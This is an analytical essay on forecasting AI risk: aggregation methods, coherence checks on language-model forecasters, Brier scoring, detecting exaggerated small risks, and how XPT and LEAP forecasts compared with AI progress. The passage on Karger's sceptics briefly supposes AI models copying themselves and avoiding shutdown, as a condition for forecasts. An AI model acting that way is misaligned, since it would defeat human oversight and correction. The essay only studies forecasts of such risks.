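The XPT's experts and superforecasters also gave percentages. One of the institute's employees, speaking for himself, expected the effect to be smaller for them, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Grace and colleagues likewise suggest that AI researchers' quantitative training may protect them. They add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates, so further examples of rare events might not lower their answers much. But this isn't strong evidence, because people who already think the risk is high have more reason to think about it. Even a modest effect would matter, since a change of scale that moved the experts' median by a factor of ten would shift it by more than the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

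### Many answers in one number

Researchers who collect many answers usually publish one summary of them, and when the probabilities are small, the choice of summary can matter more than the forecasters' disagreements about evidence. Suppose five people put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.001%, 0.1%, 3%, 10% and 40%. The mean is their sum divided by five. The median is the middle answer. The geometric mean is the fifth root of their product, so a tenfold difference between two answers counts the same whether they are 0.01% and 0.1% or 1% and 10%.

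| Summary | Original answers | Lowest answer falls to 0.000001% | Highest answer rises to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.6% | 10.6% | 18.6% |
| Median | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Geometric mean | 0.65% | 0.16% | 0.75% |

The mean of the five people's forecasts is 16 times the geometric mean. The mean depends mostly on the most worried forecasters, while the geometric mean is very sensitive to the least worried. If anyone answers zero, as seven people in the XPT did for extinction caused by AI, the geometric mean is zero.

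The best summary depends on why the forecasters disagree. If we think one of the five has the right probability but have no idea which, we should use the mean, because each answer has a one-in-five chance of being correct. If they are all making noisy estimates of the same quantity, and are as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high, the geometric mean should be closer. However, the geometric means of the probabilities of catastrophe and of no catastrophe are 0.65% and 87.9%, which add up to only 88.5% instead of 100%. Analysts can avoid this problem by taking the geometric mean of the odds, p/(1 − p), and converting the result back to a probability, which here gives 0.74%. The median doesn't require a theory of the errors, and it is a number that one of the forecasters gave, but it would be the same if the two highest answers were 4% and 5%.

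The choice between mean and median can determine whether opinion seems to have changed. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how good or bad the long-run effects of machines that outperform people would be. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while the median stayed at 5%. The means alone would suggest that researchers had become less worried, although the typical researcher apparently had not.

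Researchers also have to choose which result to put first. A headline about Karger's later project could truthfully present its two camps as far apart or as close to agreement. Their estimates of AI risk by 2100 differed by a factor of 250. Over the next 1,000 years, however, the worried camp saw a 40% chance of an AI disaster and the sceptics a 30% chance, though this second question covered a wider range of disasters, such as the death of half the world's population.

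ForecastBench is a benchmark that compares AI systems' forecasts with those of a group of superforecasters from 2024. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute summarised a LEAP survey about when AI would beat that group. The median superforecaster expected it by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, so the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group on automated forecasting progress". Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the word "bullish". Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) did not dispute the dates, but complained that many of the people who gave early ones had also written that beating the benchmark would not mean much.

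Some of their reasons concerned the benchmark's design. Many of its questions were about weather, sport and financial data, where having more data helps AI systems. The human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, so the institute had to adjust for the difficulty of later questions before comparing human and AI scores. It also tested several AI systems every two weeks, and one of them might pass by luck. If 50 systems each had an independent 2% chance of passing by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would.

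The complaint about the word "bullish" is fair, but it is somewhat unfair to the summary, which did mention that people debated the significance of the achievement. Good Judgment also has a commercial interest in the answer, and it quotes another superforecaster who thought the benchmark set a very high bar. The institute reported the forecasts correctly, but a forecast of when AI will pass a particular test is weak evidence of what the forecaster thinks about AI's judgement in general. Calling the forecasters "bullish" encourages readers to treat the forecast as a view on both.

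### Checking answers against one another

If a forecaster answers several related questions, we can check whether her answers are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. This doesn't require knowing what will happen, so we can check forecasts about 2100 today. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten such rules to test AI forecasters. (Their "consistency" is coherence, not Murphy's consistency.) One rule is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. Another is that if one event guarantees a second, the first can't be more likely than the second. A third rule breaks a forecast into cases:

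P(disaster) = P(disaster if AGI) × P(AGI) + P(disaster if no AGI) × P(no AGI)

A hypothetical forecaster gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2040. She puts the chance of a major AI disaster by 2050 at 10% if AGI has arrived by 2040 and at 1% if it hasn't. By the rule, her overall probability of a disaster should be 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1% = 3.7%. But when asked directly, she says 8%.

A trader could exploit the difference. He sells her a ticket for $8 that pays $100 if there is a disaster. He then buys two $100 tickets from her at the prices her other answers imply, paying $3 for one that pays out if there is a disaster after AGI and 70 cents for one that pays out if there is a disaster without AGI. If a disaster happens, he owes her $100 on the first ticket and she owes him $100 on one of the others. If it doesn't, neither owes anything, so he keeps $4.30 either way.

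Paleka and colleagues measure incoherence by the guaranteed profit that a trader could make in a simulated market. For an event with forecast a and its opposite with forecast b, the measure is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

If two forecasts should add up to 100% but are 50% and 60%, they score about 0.01. The researchers treat this as the smallest failure worth counting, since even a good forecaster's answers vary a little. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but they score about 0.057. This greater sensitivity near zero is useful when forecasting catastrophes, where an error of a few percentage points can be a large proportional error.

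The forecaster who said 8% can't hold all four of her answers as settled judgements, at least if she understood the questions. We don't know which answer she would change. She might lower 8% to 3.7%, or decide that a disaster without AGI is more likely than she first thought. The check gives an interviewer a reason to question her again before publishing any of the four numbers.

Researchers have to run these checks on individuals, because a group's median forecasts can be incoherent even when each person's forecasts are coherent. Suppose three forecasters divide the risk of extinction between AI and all other causes. The first gives 5% to AI and 1% to the rest, the second gives 1% to AI and 5% to the rest, and the third gives 1% to each. Their totals are 6%, 6% and 2%. Each person's numbers add up, but the medians are 1% for AI, 1% for other causes and 6% for the total.

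The sceptics in Karger's project could pass a check of this kind. They put the chance of an AI disaster at about 0.1%, and would raise it to about 1% if an evaluator concluded that AI models could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. They thought there was about a 1% chance that the evaluator would conclude this. Their answers are coherent as long as they would lower their estimate to about 0.091% if the evaluator did not. Someone who thinks an AI disaster is likely can also give coherent answers.

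Coherence seems to go along with accuracy in AI systems. Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on 2024 models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions that resolved within months. The more coherent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.85 on one set of questions and 0.49 on another, where the researchers used a different measure of incoherence. But adjusting a model's answers to make them more coherent didn't make them more accurate, or even more coherent under rules that the researchers had not used for the adjustment. Good forecasters may be coherent because they understand the subject, and adjusting a poor forecaster's numbers won't give her that understanding. These results also don't show that coherence predicts accuracy for people or for rare catastrophes.

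Coherence is also easy to fake. Suppose the forecaster in the example decides that 3.7% is her real estimate but wants to avoid alarming anyone. She keeps her 30% for AGI and divides all her disaster probabilities by ten, giving 1% with AGI, 0.1% without it and 0.37% overall. Her new answers still satisfy the rule, since 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 0.1% = 0.37%. Both sets of answers would pass a coherence check, although only the first records what she believes, and both could be far from the truth.

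## How is accuracy measured, and can it be measured for rare AI catastrophes?

We measure accuracy by comparing forecasts with what happened. The Brier score does this, but two forecasters can earn similar average scores for very different reasons. CAWCR lists nine aspects of quality that Murphy described, and notes that he also found a way to split the Brier score into three parts.

### What a Brier score is made of

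Suppose we sort a forecaster's predictions into groups by the probability she gave. In group k she gave the probability pₖ on nₖ occasions, and the event happened on a share oₖ of them. Over all N occasions, it happened on a share o. Her average Brier score is then

(1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o)

The first part is her calibration error, which is zero if events happen exactly as often as she says. The second is her discrimination, or how well she separates occasions when the event is likely from occasions when it isn't. (Meteorologists call this "resolution", but forecasting tournaments use that word for settling a question.) The formula subtracts discrimination, so more of it lowers the score. The third part is the uncertainty in the base rate, which depends only on how common the event is, so no forecaster can change it.

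The two forecasters from earlier, in the town where it rains on 20 of 100 days, are both perfectly calibrated. The first always says 20%, and the second says 80% on 20 of the days and 5% on the rest. A third forecaster sorts the days exactly as the second does but says 95% instead of 80% and 20% instead of 5%.

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score | Skill |
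|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0% |
| 80% or 5% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 56% |
| 95% or 20% | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.0925 | 42% |

The third forecaster is always 15 points too high, so his calibration error is 0.15² = 0.0225. His discrimination is 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.2)² = 0.09, the same as the second forecaster's. Anyone who knows his record can subtract 15 points from his forecasts and make them as good as hers. No such correction would make the first forecaster's as good, because a constant 20% contains no information about which days will be wet.

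The last column is the Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to a baseline's score. The baseline here is the base rate. Many questions about AI have no obvious base rate, so an analyst has to choose another baseline, and the skill score depends on that choice. For example, someone who predicts that AI systems will keep improving on a test may easily beat a coin flip but do no better than a line drawn through past results.

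Almost everyone gets an excellent Brier score when forecasting rare events. If an event happens on one occasion in 1,000, a forecaster who always says zero scores 0.001. One who always says 1%, which is ten times too high, scores 0.00108. Both scores look far better than the skilled rain forecaster's 0.07, although neither forecaster can tell when the event is more likely. The skill score helps a little, since it gives the second forecaster −8%. But CAWCR warns that it is unstable in small samples, and that rarer events need larger samples. Even with 1,000 occasions, there is a 37% chance that the event never happens. The sample base rate is then zero, so the baseline has a perfect Brier score and the skill score can't be calculated without dividing by zero.

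### Finley's tornadoes

Meteorologists faced this problem in 1884, when J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. Over three months, Finley predicted "tornado" or "no tornado" for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, usually for eight hours at a time (Murphy 1996, *The Finley Affair*).

| | Tornado | No tornado |
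|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

John Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Two months after he published the results, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time.

Gilbert proposed giving credit only for successes beyond those expected from luck. Someone who issued 100 warnings at random would have caught about 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8 tornadoes. Gilbert subtracted these lucky hits from Finley's 28, and divided by the number of occasions with a warning or a tornado or both, less the same 1.8:

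(28 − 1.8)/(123 − 1.8) = 0.216

The philosopher C. S. Peirce subtracted the share of quiet occasions on which Finley gave a false alarm from the share of tornadoes he caught:

28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523

A forecast of "never" scores zero on both measures. Finley's two scores differ so much because Peirce's formula divides his 72 false alarms by the 2,752 quiet occasions, so they barely lower his score, while in Gilbert's formula they make up most of the denominator.

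Finley could tell dangerous days from safe ones, but he made the mistake of expressing what he knew as a yes or a no. If we treat his forecasts as probabilities of 100% and 0%, his average Brier score is 0.034, almost twice as bad as the 0.018 for "never". A tornado followed 28% of his warnings and only 0.85% of his all-clears. If he had known these rates and published them as his probabilities, he would have scored 0.015 and had 14% skill over the base rate. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle arrived at the same skill figure, 0.142, in 1885 using his own formula.

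Anyone who has predicted every year that AI will not wipe out humanity has a perfect record, but that record is little evidence of forecasting skill. The same is true of someone who has always predicted no tornadoes in a place that has never had one.

Scoring only the disasters that happened is just as misleading. On the 51 occasions with tornadoes, someone who always forecast a tornado would have been right every time, while Finley was right 55% of the time. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this effect with a simulation in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, while an "extremist" took the same forecasts and added a large constant. Over all 10,000 cases, the extremist's mean squared error was about ten times the first forecaster's, at 6.96 against 0.67. But over the roughly one in twenty cases with the highest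 outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12.

Lerch and colleagues think that after most disasters, the public judges forecasters by whether they predicted the disaster. Economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis became known for their foresight, and an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, though a higher court later acquitted them. If AI causes a disaster, people who have always predicted one will look wise whether or not they had good reasons. Analysts can avoid this problem by grouping cases by what the forecaster said rather than by what happened.

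### Can scores expose an exaggerated risk?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if a forecaster systematically exaggerates very small risks, no practical amount of scoring will reveal it.

People can exaggerate small risks without meaning to. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines asking a friend for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a major eruption in the next 50 years. The friend knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower.

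Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer a long list of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that he reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to answer about a hundred million questions (10⁸) under the log score, or a trillion (10¹²) under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G.

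To check this, call G's floor ε, which is 0.01 here. The two forecasters differ only if the true probability p is below ε. In that case, G's expected Brier loss is the square of his error, (ε − p)². Averaged over all the questions, this gives F an advantage of

∫₀^ε (ε − p)² dp = ε³/3 ≈ 0.0000003

The same calculation for the log score gives an advantage of about ε²/4, or 0.000025. Both advantages are tiny because G is wrong on only one question in a hundred, and then by less than one percentage point.

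This advantage has to show through the luck in the scores. If F's average advantage per question is d, and the difference between the two forecasters' scores on a question has variance v, then the number of questions needed for a 95% chance that F comes out ahead is about

N = 2.7 × v/d²

(The 2.7 is 1.645², because a normally distributed quantity has a 95% chance of being positive if its mean is 1.645 standard deviations above zero.) Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of each forecaster's scores at about 0.1. More exactly, it is 0.25 for the log score and 0.04 for the Brier score. Including the variance from both forecasters doubles these figures, and the formula then gives about 2 billion questions for the log score and 2 trillion for the Brier score. The published numbers are lower because they leave out constant factors, so the stricter calculation has so far strengthened their case.

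However, the thought experiment gives F and G *different* questions, so the luck of both forecasters counts in full. F might do worse simply because more of her questions were close to a coin flip, or because more of them had unlikely outcomes. Forecasting tournaments normally ask everyone the same questions, which cancels out most of this luck. F and G would then give the same answer on 99 questions in 100 and get the same score on those, whatever the outcome.

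With shared questions, the advantage d stays the same, but v now includes only the questions on which the forecasters differ. Under the log score, if an event with a true probability p below ε happens, G gains ln(ε/p) on F. The variance is therefore approximately

∫₀^ε p [ln(ε/p)]² dp = ε²/4

Under the Brier score, it is approximately

∫₀^ε 4p(ε − p)² dp = ε⁴/3

Putting these into the formula gives N = 10.8/ε² for the log score and 8.1/ε² for the Brier score. If every question also has a true probability below 1%, so that F and G disagree on all of them, N falls further, to 10.8/ε and 8.1/ε.

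| Questions | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different for each forecaster | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| The same for both | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| The same for both, all with true probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

So the true requirement is about 100,000 shared questions, or about 1,000 if they all concern rare events. The last row slightly overstates F's chance of winning. Only about five of the 1,000 events would happen, and with so few, the chance is closer to 92% than 95%. But the requirement is still about a billion times smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor's figure for the Brier score. A researcher can choose the questions without knowing the true probabilities, by taking those to which F gives less than 1%. This groups the questions by forecast, as Lerch and colleagues advise.

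Narayanan and Kapoor also ask how we could choose between someone who puts a risk at 1% and someone who puts it at one in a million. If the first person gives 1% to 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, we have good reason to doubt her, because the chance of that would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, if she were right. We could also quickly distinguish between the XPT's two medians, 3% and 0.38%, if the question could be repeated. Across 260 independent dangers, a forecaster who gave each one 3% would expect about eight to happen, while a forecaster who gave each one 0.38% would expect one. If one of them was right, that forecaster would have about a 95% chance of getting the better log score.

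### What is left of the argument

Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that a forecaster can have the best *overall* score and still exaggerate small risks enormously, which remains true when all forecasters answer the same questions. Suppose F is perfect below 1% but misses by one percentage point on every question between 5% and 95%. These small errors worsen her Brier score about 270 times as much as G's floor worsens his, and her log score about 12 times as much. G will score better overall, though we would be wrong to prefer his forecast of the chance of a catastrophe. An overall ranking is therefore poor evidence about how forecasters treat rare events, and researchers have to score those forecasts separately.

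The number of questions needed also grows as the risks shrink. If G's floor were 0.01% instead of 1%, detecting it would take about 100,000 questions on events rarer than that, and nobody is likely to assemble so many. A forecaster who says 0.01% when the true probability is one in a million could therefore exaggerate for a whole career without being detected.

Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that such exaggeration is "empirically undetectable" is therefore too strong for risks of around 1%, but reasonable for much smaller ones. Even at around 1%, detecting exaggeration requires hundreds of separate questions with known answers, which forecasts of human extinction can't provide.

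### One trial at most

Bröcker and Smith (2006) write in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts* that it is "difficult, if not impossible, to usefully evaluate a single probability forecast". Extinction by 2100 is a single case that only survivors could score, and survival would be very weak evidence about which forecaster was more accurate. A forecaster who gave extinction a 3% chance gave survival 97%, and one who gave extinction 0.38% gave survival 99.62%. If we considered the two equally credible today and humanity survived to 2100, we should then favour the second by only 50.7% to 49.3%.

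One way to estimate the risk of a rare catastrophe is to study smaller disasters and extrapolate. This works fairly well for asteroids, because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that links size to frequency. It can work badly elsewhere, as titotal shows with terrorism. Researchers found that the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years followed a clear statistical pattern. Extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the data cover only three orders of magnitude in the number of deaths, and the extrapolation covers another seven. If the trend line bent very slightly downwards, the estimate would be at least 1,000 times lower. AI has caused far fewer recorded deaths than terrorism, and those deaths involved today's systems,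 not the future ones that people worry about.

A researcher could instead collect many questions about lesser AI harms, but the answers may not be independent. Suppose a tournament asks about 1,000 AI accidents, and there is a 10% chance that AI progress will be rapid. If it is, each accident has a 10% chance of happening; otherwise, none can happen. A forecaster who gives each accident a 1% chance is exactly right, but she will look alarmist if none happen (a 90% chance) and complacent if about 100 do (a 10% chance).

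If every pair of questions has a correlation ρ, the average outcome of N questions varies as much as the average of only

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In this example ρ is about 0.09, so the 1,000 questions are worth about 11. The calculation for F and G assumed that ρ was zero.

Correlation between questions also rewards gambling. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a forecaster in 2023 who must answer many questions about American politics in 2025 and thinks the presidential election is a toss-up. She can pick a winner and answer every question as if that candidate will win. She has a 50% chance of doing very well, and is much more likely to top the rankings than someone whose answers reflect their uncertainty about the election. Similarly, a forecaster's excellent record on AI since 2022 may reflect hundreds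 of good judgements or a single bet that progress would continue.

Even a large set of independent answers wouldn't show whether skill carries over from one subject to another. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an outstanding record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Her record wouldn't persuade anyone, because predicting elections is too unlike predicting aliens. Paleka and colleagues find little evidence that success on current forecasting benchmarks, which tend to cover topics that competitive forecasters enjoy, reflects a general ability. The 38 XPT questions with known outcomes are closer to AI risk, since they cover AI benchmarks along with matters such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. But a person could predict all of these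 well and still be unable to judge whether people can control a system more capable than themselves.

### Scoring the wrong event

A score measures how accurately forecasters predicted the outcome defined in a question's resolution criteria, which may not be the outcome readers care about. Forecasters on Metaculus have been answering the question *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016) for a decade. By late 2025, about 2,800 of them had contributed to a combined forecast of 96%. Readers who don't check the resolution criteria could take this to mean that machines will almost certainly match human intelligence before 2040.

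The criteria describe something narrower. They are quoted in *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, a copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold. Three expert interviewers spend two hours putting the same exam questions to a machine and to three graduate students, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. The interviewers are supposed to choose questions that favour the students, so the test isn't easy. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% on this definition, but wrote that if they believed it about intelligence in the ordinary sense, they would want governments to treat the transition to such machines as a global priority. They don't think exam results can show even whether AI will replace workers. A forecaster could therefore score almost perfectly on this question and still be wrong about the issues that led people to ask it.

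A question's wording can also exclude an event that it seems to have been written to cover. In its survey of May and June 2026, LEAP asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. On 9 June, the day before the survey closed, the AI company Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 to the public. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a more tightly controlled model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026),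 called the controls the US government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

The Forecasting Research Institute correctly decided that the order did not meet the criteria, because Anthropic had already released the models. If the government had issued the order four days earlier, before the launch, its timing would not have disqualified it.

A second case followed within two weeks. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of approved partners at first. This time the government acted before the release, but with a request rather than an order. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that OpenAI complied, and that the government had lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 by the end of June. The institute said it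 would monitor whether the events around GPT-5.6 met its criteria.

Suppose one panelist gave a 5% chance of a restricted release by the end of 2026 because she thought the US government would leave AI companies alone, and another gave 60% because he expected it to intervene. If neither case counts and nothing else happens by then, her Brier score will be 0.0025 and his will be 0.36, so she will score far better even though he understood the government better. The institute could reduce this problem by asking separately about orders before a release, orders after it, and requests that companies accept. Each question would be easier to settle, but estimating the overall chance of government intervention would require combining three overlapping forecasts.

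Questions about catastrophe have the same problem. LEAP defines a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, which is clear enough to check. It also asks about catastrophes on that scale directly caused by AI, and cause is much harder to establish. Some panelists wrote that AI is becoming so entangled with other dangers that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, while others thought that dangers such as war and disease would remain largely separate. If terrorists used an AI system to help design a virus that killed a billion people, the two groups could agree on every fact about the attack but disagree about whether AI had directly caused the deaths, and therefore about whose forecast was correct.

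## How accurate have forecasts about AI been?

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published its first comparison of the XPT's forecasts with events, when 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Participants had expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did, and forecasts in later surveys have mostly underestimated its progress too. Forecasts of how people would use AI have been too high in some cases and too low in others. Hardly any forecasts of harm from AI have reached the dates they were made for.

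### Experts, superforecasters and simple rules

The institute reported differences in accuracy in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, as the last column of the table assumes, a person one standard deviation above the median does better than about 84% of people.

| Comparison | Difference in standard deviations | Equivalent change in rank |
|---|---|---|
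| Most accurate group of participants, compared with the least accurate | 0.18 | From the 50th percentile to the 57th |
| Median of participants' forecasts, compared with individual forecasts | About 1 | From the 50th percentile to the 84th |
| Educated members of the public, compared with the median participant | −1.82 | From the 50th percentile to the 3rd |

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Even the gap between the best and worst groups was not statistically significant. The public did far worse, perhaps partly because XPT participants spent months on the tournament and could read one another's arguments.

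Individual participants failed to beat two rules that require no knowledge of the subject. One predicts no change, and the other extends the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts did better, with weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

Combining forecasts helps because people's individual mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose each forecaster's error has two parts: b, which everyone shares, and a personal error that averages zero and has variance s². Her expected squared error is b² + s². If the personal errors are independent, the expected squared error of the average of n forecasts is

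b² + s²/n

Averaging 100 forecasts removes 99% of the squared error that comes from forecasters' individual mistakes, but none of the error they share. Taking the median similarly corrects for a participant who misread a graph, but not for a widespread belief that AI will progress slowly.

The choice of questions also favoured the simple rules. Many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Predicting "no change" does well on such questions for the same reason that "no tornado" was right on most of the occasions Finley forecast. It would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks.

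### Four surprises about AI

The institute calculated the probability each group had given to the results AI systems later achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
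| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, since neither gave any of the four results an even chance. The experts gave each result a higher probability than the superforecasters did, but how much this counts in their favour depends on whether the results were independent. If they were, multiplying the probabilities would give all four together a chance of about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts', which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

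But the results weren't independent, because the same improvements in language models contributed to all of them. At the other extreme, if a gold medal guaranteed the other three results, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the medal. The results would then favour the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, or less than 4 to 1. The lower ratio is probably closer to the truth. The 38 questions also included other measures of AI progress, so these four may be the most striking cases rather than typical ones.

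The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

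The experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture, which may help explain why the two groups tied overall. The AI and climate experts were mostly different people, so the pattern doesn't mean that any one person was too hopeful about everything. But always trusting the group that predicted faster change would have worked well for AI and badly for climate technology.

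### Forecasts of capability since the XPT

Many forecasters still underestimate AI progress, even after several years of rapid advances. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

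A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four best systems had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. A system able to solve 14% of such problems would get five or more right about 5% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation, though it becomes more likely if many systems take the test. The small number of problems gives more reason to doubt that AI had become several times better at programming, since GPT-5.2 solved only two more problems than the earlier systems had solved together.

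Participants in LEAP's spring 2026 survey forecast a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks. An AI system's "80% time horizon" is how long people take to do the tasks that it completes successfully 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours.

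The experts' figure implies that the record would double about every seven months, so these weren't timid forecasts. But on 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Forecasting Research Institute staff noted that this was already within the range of the experts' and superforecasters' predictions, with more than seven months of the year left. Because the forecasts were for the longest horizon reached by the end of the year, the public's median was already too low. The experts' median would be too high only if no system beat Mythos by at least 18 minutes before the year ended. Some panelists may also have seen the new result before answering, in which case the median overstates the panel's foresight.

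The same survey's longer-range forecasts were for slower progress. The median expert thought AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. If the record had kept doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours, it would have passed eight hours in the second half of 2027.

The median superforecaster's prediction that AI would beat the human group on ForecastBench by 2028 may also have been too cautious. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters. The institute could not distinguish their scores statistically, so the systems had not yet clearly won. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political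 questions. He now thinks they are close, though he works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

Some short-range forecasts have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey that asked people to predict benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The median forecasts were about right on RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. They were fairly close on OSWorld, which tests computer use, and on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts often said the benchmark looked hard instead of extending the existing trend. In the XPT, too, extending a simple trend did at least as well as people's judgement.

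Most errors in forecasting AI capabilities have therefore been underestimates, and none of these surveys greatly overestimated AI progress on a benchmark. This could reflect a lasting bias among forecasters or a single surprise, the faster than expected progress from 2022 to 2026. If progress slowed sharply next year, forecasters who had learned to raise their estimates would start to overestimate it.

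Forecasters have slightly raised their estimates of AI's impact. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked how large that impact would be by 2040, using a ten-level scale where credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among people who answered both times, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. If forecasters were already using all the evidence they had, nobody should have been able to predict the direction of these changes. One upward revision proves little, but if the panel keeps revising upwards, its members could improve their forecasts by making the next revision early.

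### The Millennium Prize Problems

LEAP also asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. By 2025, mathematicians had solved only one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a survey from that August and September. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the problems by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

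About a year later, AI had contributed to solving two. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* reproduces the announcement and notes that it came with a version of the solution checked in Lean, a computer language for verifying proofs. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) calls this perhaps the most momentous event in the history of modern mathematics.

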